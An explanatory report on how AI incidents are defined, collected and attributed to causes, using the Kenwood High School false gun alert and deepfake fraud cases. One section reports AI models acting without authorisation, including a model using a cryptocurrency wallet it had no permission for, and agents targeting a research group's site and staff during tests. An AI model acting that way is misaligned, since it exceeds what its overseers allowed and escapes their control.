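# Recurring causes of documented AI harm in fraud, commerce and mental health

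## What an AI incident is and what it means to name its cause

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Public collections now hold well over a thousand reported cases. In some, a criminal uses AI to imitate a familiar voice or face and persuades a victim to hand over money. In others, a shop's chatbot promises a customer something the shop never approved, or a person in distress confides in a chatbot for months and comes to harm. Fraud, commerce and mental health have different regulators and experts, but the explanations people offer for these cases overlap considerably, and the most common are weak controls, overtrust and poor product design. To judge those explanations, a reader needs to know what counts as an incident and what someone claims by naming its cause.

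### Incidents, near misses and the parties to them

The definition above is a short form of the one in use at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* dates it to May 2024. The full wording, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) quote in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, lists four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
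- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Money lost to a scam counts as harm to property, and a psychiatric crisis counts as harm to health. Because the definition covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", a system that only produces text or an alert can be part of an incident if somebody acts on the output and harm follows.

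A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a faked call from the boss that an accountant sees through in time. The OECD uses a wider term, "AI hazard", for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Mia Hoffmann of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes its entries as incidents of "harm or near misses". The database's use of "incident" therefore covers both what the OECD calls an incident and some of what it calls a hazard. Its editors also record allegations. One entry, about an alert at Parkville High School, near Baltimore, on 7 November 2025, lists the security company Omnilert as the alleged developer of a system that harmed the school's students. According to the news story behind the entry, the school relocated students and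 the police found no threat. Under the OECD's wording, one could argue that this was an incident, because the fright and disruption were real, or that it was a hazard.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is broader still. It includes automated systems that few engineers would call AI, and it covers public disputes as well as harmful events.

A developer builds an AI system, a deployer puts it into service, and a user interacts with it. A third party is someone harmed by a system they did not use. One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, as Hoffmann points out, but if it built a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer would be the deployer and its customers would be the users.

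### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School near Baltimore, was eating Doritos while waiting outside with friends after football practice. The school's cameras fed a program from Omnilert that searches images for objects resembling guns, and the program flagged him. About twenty minutes later, police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found a bag of chips.

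Omnilert was the developer here, and it also helps run the service, because it employs people who screen alerts before schools see them. The school system was the deployer. The security staff, the principal and the police officers who received alerts were users. Allen and his friends were third parties.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the fullest official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the school system's head of safety, a school safety manager and a school safety facilitator with the county police had reviewed the alert, ruled out the threat and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious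 person with a weapon.

The school system's account leaves out an earlier human review. A spokesman for Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team had looked at the image first and "verified and forwarded" it because it closely resembled a gun. Both reviews took place before the principal acted, and the later reviewers got it right.

It is less clear what the principal passed on. The school system says only that the principal "reported the alert". Four of the teenagers filed a lawsuit in November 2026, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law summarizes in *Omnilert Litigation*. In that summary, the students' lawyers allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the resource officer forwarded it to the county police. They also allege that officers handcuffed and searched all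 four teenagers, whereas the first news reports focused only on Allen. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The school system was also inconsistent about its own rules. Its spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should work with the central security office. Under the written protocol, other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes".

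Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported its findings in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened it from a text message, watched the clip and enlarged the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". According to the Baltimore Banner, which reported these findings, the principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police who had already cleared the grounds.

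People even disagree about what caused the false alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of his hand. When police showed Allen the picture, he said it looked like a bag of chips. Several officers also studied the image after the search and concluded that it looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News's description of the footage in *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified*.

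### Four senses of "cause"

The question of what caused the handcuffing has at least three sensible answers: the software's mistake, the school system's handling of the alert, and the conduct of the police. These answers are compatible because each names a cause in a different sense.

The proximate cause is the last link in the chain of events before the harm. A contributing cause is a condition that made the harm more likely or more severe. A root cause is a contributing cause far back in the chain that somebody could fix to prevent the same kind of event from happening again. A failure mode is the specific way the system, or the people and rules around it, went wrong. For example, "A cancelled alert reached the police as a live one" describes a failure mode, and investigators can then look for its causes.

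Ezell and colleagues take their approach from fields such as aviation, where accident investigators have long worked this way. One standard scheme there sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, poor supervision, and the practices of the organisation. The Kenwood incident fits this scheme fairly well. The principal's report to the resource officer was the act, and a phone display that could hide a cancellation was a condition behind it. Supervision seems to have been poor, since the school system said it had trained its principals but produced no attendance logs to prove it. The decision to send alerts to so many people was an organisational practice.

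Hoffmann's version of this idea is the "chain of harm", the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the harmful outcome. CSET's researchers count a case as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. "Direct" is best read as meaning that the harm can be traced back, step by step, to something the system did. Humans can act in between, because Hoffmann's scheme includes failures of human oversight among its six mechanisms of harm. The Kenwood case meets this test because the officers came in response to a report that began with the software's alert, even though other people had withdrawn that alert in the meantime.

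To find out which links mattered, investigators and courts use a counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. They ask whether the harm would have happened without a given link. Without the software's flag, it almost certainly would not have, since no published account mentions anyone who found the teenagers suspicious beforehand. Without the principal's report, it probably would not have either, because the safety office had closed the matter. If the officers had kept their guns holstered and asked a few questions first, the police visit would still have happened, but it would have been much milder.

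The test has known weaknesses. It counts too many things as causes, including football practice, because the handcuffing would not have happened without it. It can also miss causes. If two members of staff had each phoned the police, and either call would have been enough, the test would find that neither call caused the response. The result also depends on what one imagines in place of the factor being removed, which might be no detector at all or the same detector with a stricter threshold.

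The answer is often a guess. The school system responded with retraining, but a better trained principal might still have missed the message, because an enlarged picture had covered it up. Sending alerts to fewer people seems more likely to help, since a principal who never receives an alert cannot pass it on. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software and sends alerts only to its security team, whose director told *The Baltimore Banner* that "principals are not security experts". That is weak evidence, though, because it is one official's opinion from a smaller district.

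### Who answers for which link

The police response was the proximate cause. Officers drew the guns and put on the handcuffs, so the police department should answer questions about the use of force. The department says its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

The handling of the alert was a contributing cause, and probably the root cause too. The school system sent alerts to people who had no part in judging them, and nothing in the process stopped a cancelled alert from reaching a police dispatcher. This suggests that the fault lies with the school system as the deployer, and partly with Omnilert if the format of its messages made a cancellation easy to miss.

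The model's error started the incident, which points to Omnilert as developer but doesn't settle how much blame it deserves. The superintendent of schools said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for humans to check, and there is some truth to this. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software had flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that went on to the schools over two years called for the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not wrong 99 percent of the time. But alerts with no real threat behind them were routine, and everyone who ran the system had reason to expect them. The harm would not have happened without the false alarm, but it also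 would not have happened if the alarm had stayed cancelled.

Many incidents are documented through lawsuits, where "cause" has a legal meaning. A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm to carry liability, and it need not be the last cause before the harm. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), the law professor Michele Gilman says that what school officials and police did later does not necessarily erase Omnilert's own negligence. The students are suing all three, accusing Omnilert of negligence, school officials of inadequate procedures and the police of unlawful stops and searches.

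Considering each link separately also shows what a finding covers. The inspector general found no racial bias in the way the software flagged Allen, who is Black. His grandfather disputes that, and has also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white. The finding concerns the software, so it doesn't answer his question about the principal.

### Weak controls, overtrust and poor product design

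A control is a check, limit or procedure meant to prevent an AI system's output or action from causing harm. Controls are weak when they are missing, easy to bypass or not binding. At Kenwood, the review worked as a control and cancelled the alert, but the cancellation did not bind anyone who handled the alert afterwards.

Overtrust means relying on an AI system more than its reliability at the task warrants. It may have contributed to the incident at Kenwood, although a principal who sees a picture of a possible gun and calls for help could simply be cautious.

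Poor product design means choices about how a product looks, conveys information or behaves make harm more likely, even when the underlying model works as its developer intended. For example, an alert might fill a phone screen while its cancellation arrives as an easily missed text message.

A model error is a wrong output, such as detecting a gun where there is a bag of chips. Weak controls, overtrust and poor design help explain why a wrong output hurt someone, and they can also cause harm when the output is what the developer wanted. Malicious use differs from all of these because somebody intends the harm. The OECD describes a woman who gave scammers 830,000 euros after deepfakes (AI-made images and video of a real person) convinced her that she was in touch with Brad Pitt. The software worked properly in that case. If a check on the payments would have stopped the loss, weak controls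 also contributed, but that would not make the scammers any less guilty.

One incident usually has several causes, and Hoffmann notes that several mechanisms of harm can operate at once. Researchers who want to count causes often have to pick one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and gave each a single primary failure mode, the one closest to the harm. It classified Kenwood as a failure of the system's robustness and reliability, with the lack of a "human confirmation step" as a contributing factor. The official timeline contradicts that contributing factor, since people reviewed the alert twice. The primary label is also odd under the study's own rule, because the detector's mistake is the step furthest from the handcuffing. Jiao and colleagues partly concede this when they call the model error ordinary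 and attribute the severity to the escalation procedure around it. Someone who knew the case only from the dataset would try to improve the detector and would leave in place the route by which a cancelled alert reached the police.

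## How collections of AI incidents are compiled

How a list of AI incidents is compiled determines much of what a count of their causes will show. There are four main public lists. Editors build the AI Incident Database by hand, largely from links that the public sends in. The AIAAIC repository relies on crowdsourcing. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to pick cases out of the daily news. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT (the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them.

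### From news story to numbered entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database usually begins when somebody submits a link to a news article, court filing or official notice. Anyone can submit one, and the editors also look for cases themselves. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor then stores the document as a "report", with its full text, author and publication date, and searches the database for the same event. A new event gets an incident ID number and a neutral summary of about 500 characters, while a report on an event already in the database goes under the existing ID.

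Under these rules Kenwood would count as one incident, because the first news stories, the school system's timeline, the inspector general's findings and the students' lawsuit a year later all concern the same evening. McGregor (2021) introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. He wanted several reports per incident because people often disagree about what happened. His example was Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which had 18 reports and a continuing dispute over how much people or technology were to blame. He treated the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest, since heavily covered incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both.

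To get a number, an event has to pass five questions:

- Is there a specific event, and not only a trend or a worry?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the AI help produce the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

Editors answer the third question with a version of the but-for test. The rules exclude forecasts, routine outages and errors confined to tests or private drafts. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on normally doesn't count as an incident.

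Because an entry needs only one source and the editors don't investigate, many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". An entry establishes that somebody publicly made a claim with some support, but not that the claim is true.

Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A voice-cloning scam can be included if a bank employee stops the transfer, but a case in which a robot detects its own odd movement and shuts itself down usually can't, because the safeguard was built in. So the database holds many cases in which controls failed and few in which they worked. It would probably have no entry for Kenwood, for example, if the cancelled alert there had stayed cancelled. A reader who finds a weak control behind most of a few hundred entries learns how harm occurs, but very little about how often controls fail.

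The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. It probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire an ID when they find a duplicate. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a total of 1,140 for August 2025.

### Crowdsourcing, news feeds and language models

The AIAAIC repository grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, began keeping before the AI Incident Database opened. It can include a public controversy over an algorithm even if nobody can point to an injury or a loss. Its records have been less detailed than those of the AI Incident Database. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) compared the fields in several collections and found that the AI Incident Database had fields for a start date, an end date, the developer and the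 party responsible for the system, while AIAAIC recorded a year, the countries, the sectors and the operators. Researchers can't trace monthly trends from the year alone, and a single field for "operators" makes it hard to separate a developer's mistake from a deployer's.

The OECD's monitor involves far less human judgment about individual cases. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day touch on AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the majority label, so if two out of three articles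 look like hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles, which the software picks partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.

Around ten events a day remain after these steps, which fits the Anti-Corruption Report's figure of roughly 330 a month in 2025. By mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than nine times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's total includes hazards, so this difference doesn't mean that the AI Incident Database misses eight out of nine incidents. For example, one of the newest OECD items that September was about a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulated environment. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably have filed it as an "issue", their word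 for a harm that has yet to happen, and given it no incident ID.

The monitor may also overcount incidents because its software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A further step compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already on file, which should catch some of the repeats. But at Kenwood, the official findings came weeks after the event and the lawsuit came a year after it, and in a case like that, either could be counted as a new incident. The summary is also not updated after the model writes it from the earliest coverage, which at Kenwood focused on one of the four teenagers.

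The OECD doesn't verify the articles and describes the collection as a starting point. Its own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which is what the monitor measures.

MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents because reading and coding them by hand is slow. A company called Arcola AI runs the model on reports from the AI Incident Database and has it apply several classification schemes. The model labels each incident by whether somebody caused the harm on purpose. Under MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, it also rates the incident's severity in 13 categories, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from an older scheme by CSET. The MIT team added others, including psychological harm, which makes the tracker more useful for mental health cases.

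The model stores a short justification with every label, so a person can look up why it labelled a case "intentional". The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* acknowledges that mistakes remain. MIT reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. In June 2026 it also published a pilot study, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, which compared eight language models with expert reviewers. Human-level agreement is a reasonable standard for a labelling tool, but it is less reassuring if the experts themselves are inconsistent. Good labels also can't fix flaws in the underlying list of incidents. The tracker and the database use the same entries, so if both show a lot of fraud, that is only one piece of evidence.

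### What counts as one incident, and when it happened

Even careful editors have trouble deciding where an incident begins and ends. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) searched the database's first 750 or so incidents for cases that were hard to fit to their own rules. They give examples rather than counts, so the study shows which problems arise but not what proportion of entries have them.

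Their clearest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and also when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. An editor could reasonably record one incident or a separate incident for every family, and the database lists one.

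Widely used products also raise this difficulty, because a chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in nearly the same way even if it fails rarely. The editors created the category "variant" for separate events that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. For organised campaigns, the 2026 rules allow one ID for the whole operation and another for a well-documented part of it.

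Such choices mean that a category's share of incidents can't stand in for its share of victims or of money lost. For example, incidents 1824 and 1477 each add one to the count of fraud. In the first, prosecutors allege that a Taiwanese romance scam ring used voice-changing software and defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least 28 million US dollars. In the second, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a Florida couple's missing puppy to ask the couple for a vet's fee.

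Incidents are hard to date mainly when the harm builds up slowly. Editors prefer the date of the event, then the date when harm first occurred. If they can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or complaint, and as a last resort the date of publication. This works well for a bank transfer but badly for somebody who confided in a chatbot for eight months and gradually got worse, because no single day is the obvious choice. If several such cases are dated by their lawsuits, a cluster in one month may reflect when the lawyers filed more than when people were harmed.

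It can also be hard to establish who or what was responsible for an incident. Paeth and colleagues note that outsiders often don't know which model was involved or how it was configured. Developers and deployers know more, but their logs may be incomplete or lost. Some causal questions have no verifiable answer. Paeth and colleagues favour marking each finding as "known" or "potential", as annotators already do under one of the schemes attached to the database. At the time, annotators had applied that scheme to only 188 incidents. Annotators using the CSET scheme still disagreed after several rounds of clearer definitions and examples, partly because their backgrounds differed.

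Incident collections are worst at capturing small harms spread over many people. If a chatbot's behavior made a million users slightly lonelier, there might be no event to record and no identifiable victim. MIT's severity scale also misses such harms because it rates incidents one at a time.

### How one editor's reading changed the mix

The AI Incident Database added 109 incident IDs between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026) sorted them into eleven themes in *AI Incident Roundup*. The largest theme, with 22 IDs, was scams and consumer fraud that used synthetic media (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video). Chatbots and AI companions had nine.

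The batch has 22 IDs for scams and nine for harm from chatbots, but this doesn't show that AI fraud is more than twice as common, because the counts depend on where the editor searched. Atherton spent those months searching news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans for cases that the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scam IDs come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. They are mostly fake videos in which a well-known doctor or journalist appears to recommend a cream or a pill, and seven of the nine date from 2023 or 2024. Without those nine, scams drop from 20 percent of the batch to 13 percent, and there are 13 scam IDs to nine for chatbots.

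The chatbot group also mixes different kinds of incident, so its total is not a count of mental health cases. It includes a lawsuit over a Colorado man's suicide and a user who grieved when a customised ChatGPT "boyfriend" lost its memory of their conversations. It also includes a Chinese chatbot that reportedly insulted somebody who wanted help with code, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the police before a school shooting in Canada.

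The following batch shows the same effect on a larger scale. According to Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the database added 148 IDs from May to July 2026, including 27 scams and 11 chatbot cases. Political influence operations rose from 16 IDs to 25, but judging by the titles, 14 of the 25 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Without those entries, the category would have fallen to 11. Atherton had noticed AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backwards through earlier cases.

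Atherton explains this and warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The searches were still worthwhile because they preserved cases that international media had ignored, and a database of only English-language news would be worse. But someone who sees only the totals can't distinguish better coverage of a place or a type of harm from a rise in that harm.

### Selection bias

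This problem is called selection bias, distortion that arises because some kinds of event are more likely than others to be recorded. The number of entries for a harm is the number of times it happened multiplied by the fraction of cases that somebody reported and an editor or software accepted, and the collections don't contain that fraction.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two harms each happen 100,000 times a year, and that people report the first 2 percent of the time and the second 0.1 percent of the time. A database that accepts every report will hold 2,000 entries for the first harm and 100 for the second, so the first will appear to be 20 times as common. If journalists take more interest in the second harm the next year and its reporting rate rises to 0.2 percent, the database will gain 200 entries for it instead of 100. That could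 be mistaken for a doubling of cases, even though the harm still happens 100,000 times a year.

No one knows the real reporting rates in fraud, commerce or mental health, but it is possible to guess the direction of some differences. A deepfake advertisement is public, and the person whose face it uses has a strong reason to complain. In November 2026 the Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned about an altered video of one of its surgeons promoting a supposed parasite remedy. The warning became the source for Incident 1819, and it didn't have to name anyone who had lost money. Dependence on a chatbot develops in private, and a case may surface only after a death, a lawsuit or an interview with a journalist. In commerce, a shopper who loses twenty dollars to a chatbot's mistake will probably complain to the shop, if to anyone, and an editor might well class the loss as ordinary inconvenience.

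A suicide is far more likely to reach the news than a small theft, so the mental health entries probably lean towards the worst outcomes, while the fraud entries include many attempts with no known victim. This makes it hard to compare the average severity of the two groups.

The same distortion affects which causes a collection records. A family that sues a chatbot's developer has a strong reason to describe the product's design in detail, because the developer controls it. The complaint will give less space to the harmed person's other troubles. A fact-checker who exposes a fake video will describe the fake and may never find out whether a bank could have stopped the payment. So a collection that relies on lawsuits in one area and fact-checks in another could show poor design as the cause in the first and malicious use in the second, even if weak controls mattered equally in both.

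The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* makes some of the skew visible. It links to charts of the delay between incidents and their first reports, the publications that supply the most reports, and the people who submit the most. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 96 named people had submitted reports, a small group to cover the world. Such charts can show that one country or newspaper dominates, but not how much is missing elsewhere. The OECD instead compared incidents with AI news in general. It found that incidents had been getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth in raw totals may come from more journalism about AI.

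### What companies disclose about themselves

Press reports and lawsuits reveal little about what happens inside an AI company before anyone outside notices. OpenAI partly filled this gap after a July 2026 incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face, when it set up a public page for cases in which its models had misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. In each, a model failed to follow instructions or took actions that its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. In one case, a model in testing made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

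Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI needed that long even with its own logs, so outside editors had very little chance of finding the cases on their own.

This kind of source has its own selection bias. A company can disclose only what its monitoring catches, and it decides what to publish and how to describe it. Atherton and McGregor advise editors that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did while remaining "self-protective about responsibility". Affected organisations can provide a second account. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a report on AI agents that had targeted its website and staff during safety tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs. The report, which is the source for Incident 1828, leaves out the models' names because Epoch had not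 verified them.

These disclosures add almost nothing on fraud or mental health, because OpenAI's 19 cases concern what its models did without authorisation, not what happened to users in distress. They are more relevant to commerce, where businesses increasingly let agents handle money and customer accounts. If more developers publish their agents' failures, the number and share of incidents involving agents in the databases will rise, and some of that increase will come from greater openness.

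Other disclosures never become public. In April 2025 MITRE, an American nonprofit, launched a site where companies can confidentially report AI incidents, including voice cloning. Because the reports are confidential, companies probably submit cases they would otherwise keep to themselves, but outside researchers can't count them.

### What the collections can show

The collections are still useful. McGregor built the AI Incident Database to show what can go wrong when somebody deploys a given system, and one good case can be enough for that. In his example, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and writes requirements to prevent a repeat. The manager can see that this is possible without knowing whether it happens once in a thousand recommendations or once in a billion.

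The collections are also useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had planned for. The puppy in Incident 1477 went missing in January 2026. In April, scammers reportedly tried the same trick on another Florida family, using images of their missing dog. Two cases are too few for a statistic, but animal shelters and lost-pet websites can learn from them that scammers can take a photograph from a "missing" notice, make a convincing picture of the animal on a vet's table, and ask frightened owners for money.

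For this purpose, the quality of a case matters more than the number of similar ones. The Kenwood case has an official timeline, an inspector general's findings, police footage and competing accounts from the people involved, so a reader can follow the alert from one person to the next and see where the process failed. Fifty entries that each rest on a single short news story would be less useful, because most of them wouldn't show where a control was missing or whether anybody had trusted the system too much. To learn how often any of this happens, a researcher would need figures that the collections lack, such as the number of payments a bank processed or the number of people who used a chatbot, and a way to find unreported harm.

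## What studies of hundreds of incidents report about causes

Four recent studies sort reported incidents by cause, and their main findings seem to conflict. In Hoffmann's sample from the AI Incident Database, the most common cause was an AI system getting something wrong. A team at Carnegie Mellon University found that the most common cause was people using AI in harmful ways. Researchers at the University of Waterloo mostly blamed decisions by organisations, and Jiao and colleagues pointed to the settings in which companies and institutions exposed children to AI. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which incidents the researchers chose and what they counted as a cause.

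### Systems that get things wrong

CSET's researchers had already annotated more than 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, and Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from the patterns that kept recurring in them. Nobody had picked those entries at random, so Hoffmann then tried the mechanisms out on a random sample of 200. Three of the six are intentional:

- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app for making fake nude pictures.
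- **Misuse:** a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends, against the developer's intentions.
- **Attacks:** somebody hacks or tricks a system into harmful behaviour.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failure:** a system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the person supervising a system doesn't notice its mistake or doesn't overrule it.
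- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but hurts people because of where somebody has deployed it. Starbucks, for example, used software that matched staff to expected customers, and its workers got unpredictable hours at short notice.

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents (45 percent) to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. An incident could have several mechanisms, and some of the 89 had other causes too. In one AI failure, an Arkansas algorithm that set the hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of those in the programme. People complained for a long time, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look, which suggests that the controls were weak too.

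Human oversight can also fail for reasons other than overtrust. American doctors use a tool called NarxCare that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Some follow the score because they fear losing their licence if they appear to prescribe too much, rather than because they trust it.

Hoffmann's method leans slightly towards unintentional causes, because in borderline cases Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the cause was misuse or harm by design, because outsiders rarely know what model a wrongdoer used or who built it.

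### People who use AI to do harm

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied only systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They took 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it. Two of the researchers coded each incident for every failure mode that applied. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed that harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision was a mistake.

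The sample includes 301 use-related failures. The subtypes add up to 308, so 301 seems to be the number of incidents with at least one of them, which would be 60 percent of the sample. Somebody used AI maliciously in 198 incidents. In 80 incidents, people used it where others expected human work or didn't want AI. Models hallucinated, meaning they stated something false as if it were fact, in 56 incidents, and safety guardrails failed in only 13.

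Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video. Among incidents that harmed users, hallucination was the most common failure. The two groups need different protection, because a warning label inside an app doesn't reach people who don't use the app.

The study is more informative about fraud than about mental health. Malicious use was the most frequent failure in cases of financial and business harm, and most of those involved deepfake scams, fraud or extortion. Li and colleagues also list 69 cases of psychological harm, but 46 of them concern sexualised images. Over-reliance and addiction account for one case each, so the 69 cases provide almost no evidence about people who become attached to a chatbot.

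*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, or 9 percent, compared with 40 percent in Li and colleagues' sample. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues included only generative AI, which leaves out systems such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. They contrast their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues, who classified 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most of the harm was not malicious and that it mostly fell on the people using the system.

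### Organisations and the settings they choose

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents that AIAAIC had recorded for 2023 and 2024. Each incident could have more than one cause. Organisational causes appear in 117 incidents (58 percent), human causes in 69 (34 percent) and technical causes in 25 (12 percent). Developers' decisions to build in problematic functions appear in 10, and government causes, such as gaps in the law, in 8.

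The most prominent organisational cause was that companies had not properly told people how AI would use their data, or had not asked for their consent. This makes the 58 percent less surprising, because a collection of privacy incidents will contain many organisations that used personal data without asking. The selection also depended on AIAAIC's labels. Hadan and colleagues checked 20 reports that lacked the "privacy" or "ethics" label and found that 12 met the study's definitions. They judged that these cases followed the same patterns and left them out.

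This research defines causes unusually broadly. The human causes include malicious use, trusting AI too much and trusting it too little. One example of too little trust is South Korea's plan for AI-powered textbooks, which the government delayed after more than 56,000 parents objected. Few engineers would call the parents' distrust a cause of harm, although it did cause the controversy.

Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents from the OECD's monitor. They sorted the failure modes, one per incident, into four families:

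- human, organisational and contextual deployment failures: 779 incidents (59 percent)
- misuse and abuse: 297 (22 percent)
- model behaviour and technical failures: 196 (15 percent)
- privacy and data handling: 59 (4 percent)

The most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms", which means using AI in a way that breaks expectations about safety, age or consent in that setting. In 2023, for instance, Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this primarily as a problem with where Snap put the chatbot, not as a defect in the model.

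Another 146 incidents (11 percent) have the label "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". Anthropomorphic design makes a system seem like a person with feelings. The label therefore combines users trusting a system too much with developers making it seem human. These two causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies, and the combined count doesn't measure how common either is.

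### One deepfake under four schemes

*Incident 1384* in the AI Incident Database is useful for comparing the schemes because the story is simple. A man from north-east Ohio, whom the entry calls Ray, reportedly saw a video on social media in which a deepfake of Elton John promised easy income from an online store. People who claimed to be representatives told him to open accounts and credit cards, and he authorised charges that reached about $20,000. The entry dates the incident to 23 October 2025 and reports that he later received a $9,400 credit on one card. The only source is a News 5 Cleveland story, listed in the database as *Report 6886*.

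None of the four studies includes this incident. The coding that follows is the author's own, based on the rules that the researchers published.

Under Hoffmann's scheme, the harm was intentional. It was harm by design if somebody built the software for fraud, and misuse if the scammers used an ordinary video or voice generator. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developers only as makers of deepfake and synthetic audio technology, so the case would join the 48 that Hoffmann couldn't resolve. It wasn't an AI failure, because the video apparently did what the scammers wanted, or a failure of human oversight, because Ray wasn't supervising an AI system. It could also count as integration harm if the social media platform's software pushed the video to him, but the entry doesn't record how he came across it.

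Under Li and colleagues' scheme, the only clear cause is malicious use. The scammers were the users of the AI, so both Ray and Elton John were third parties. There is no evidence about the generator's guardrails, so a coder could only suspect that it should have refused to imitate a celebrity.

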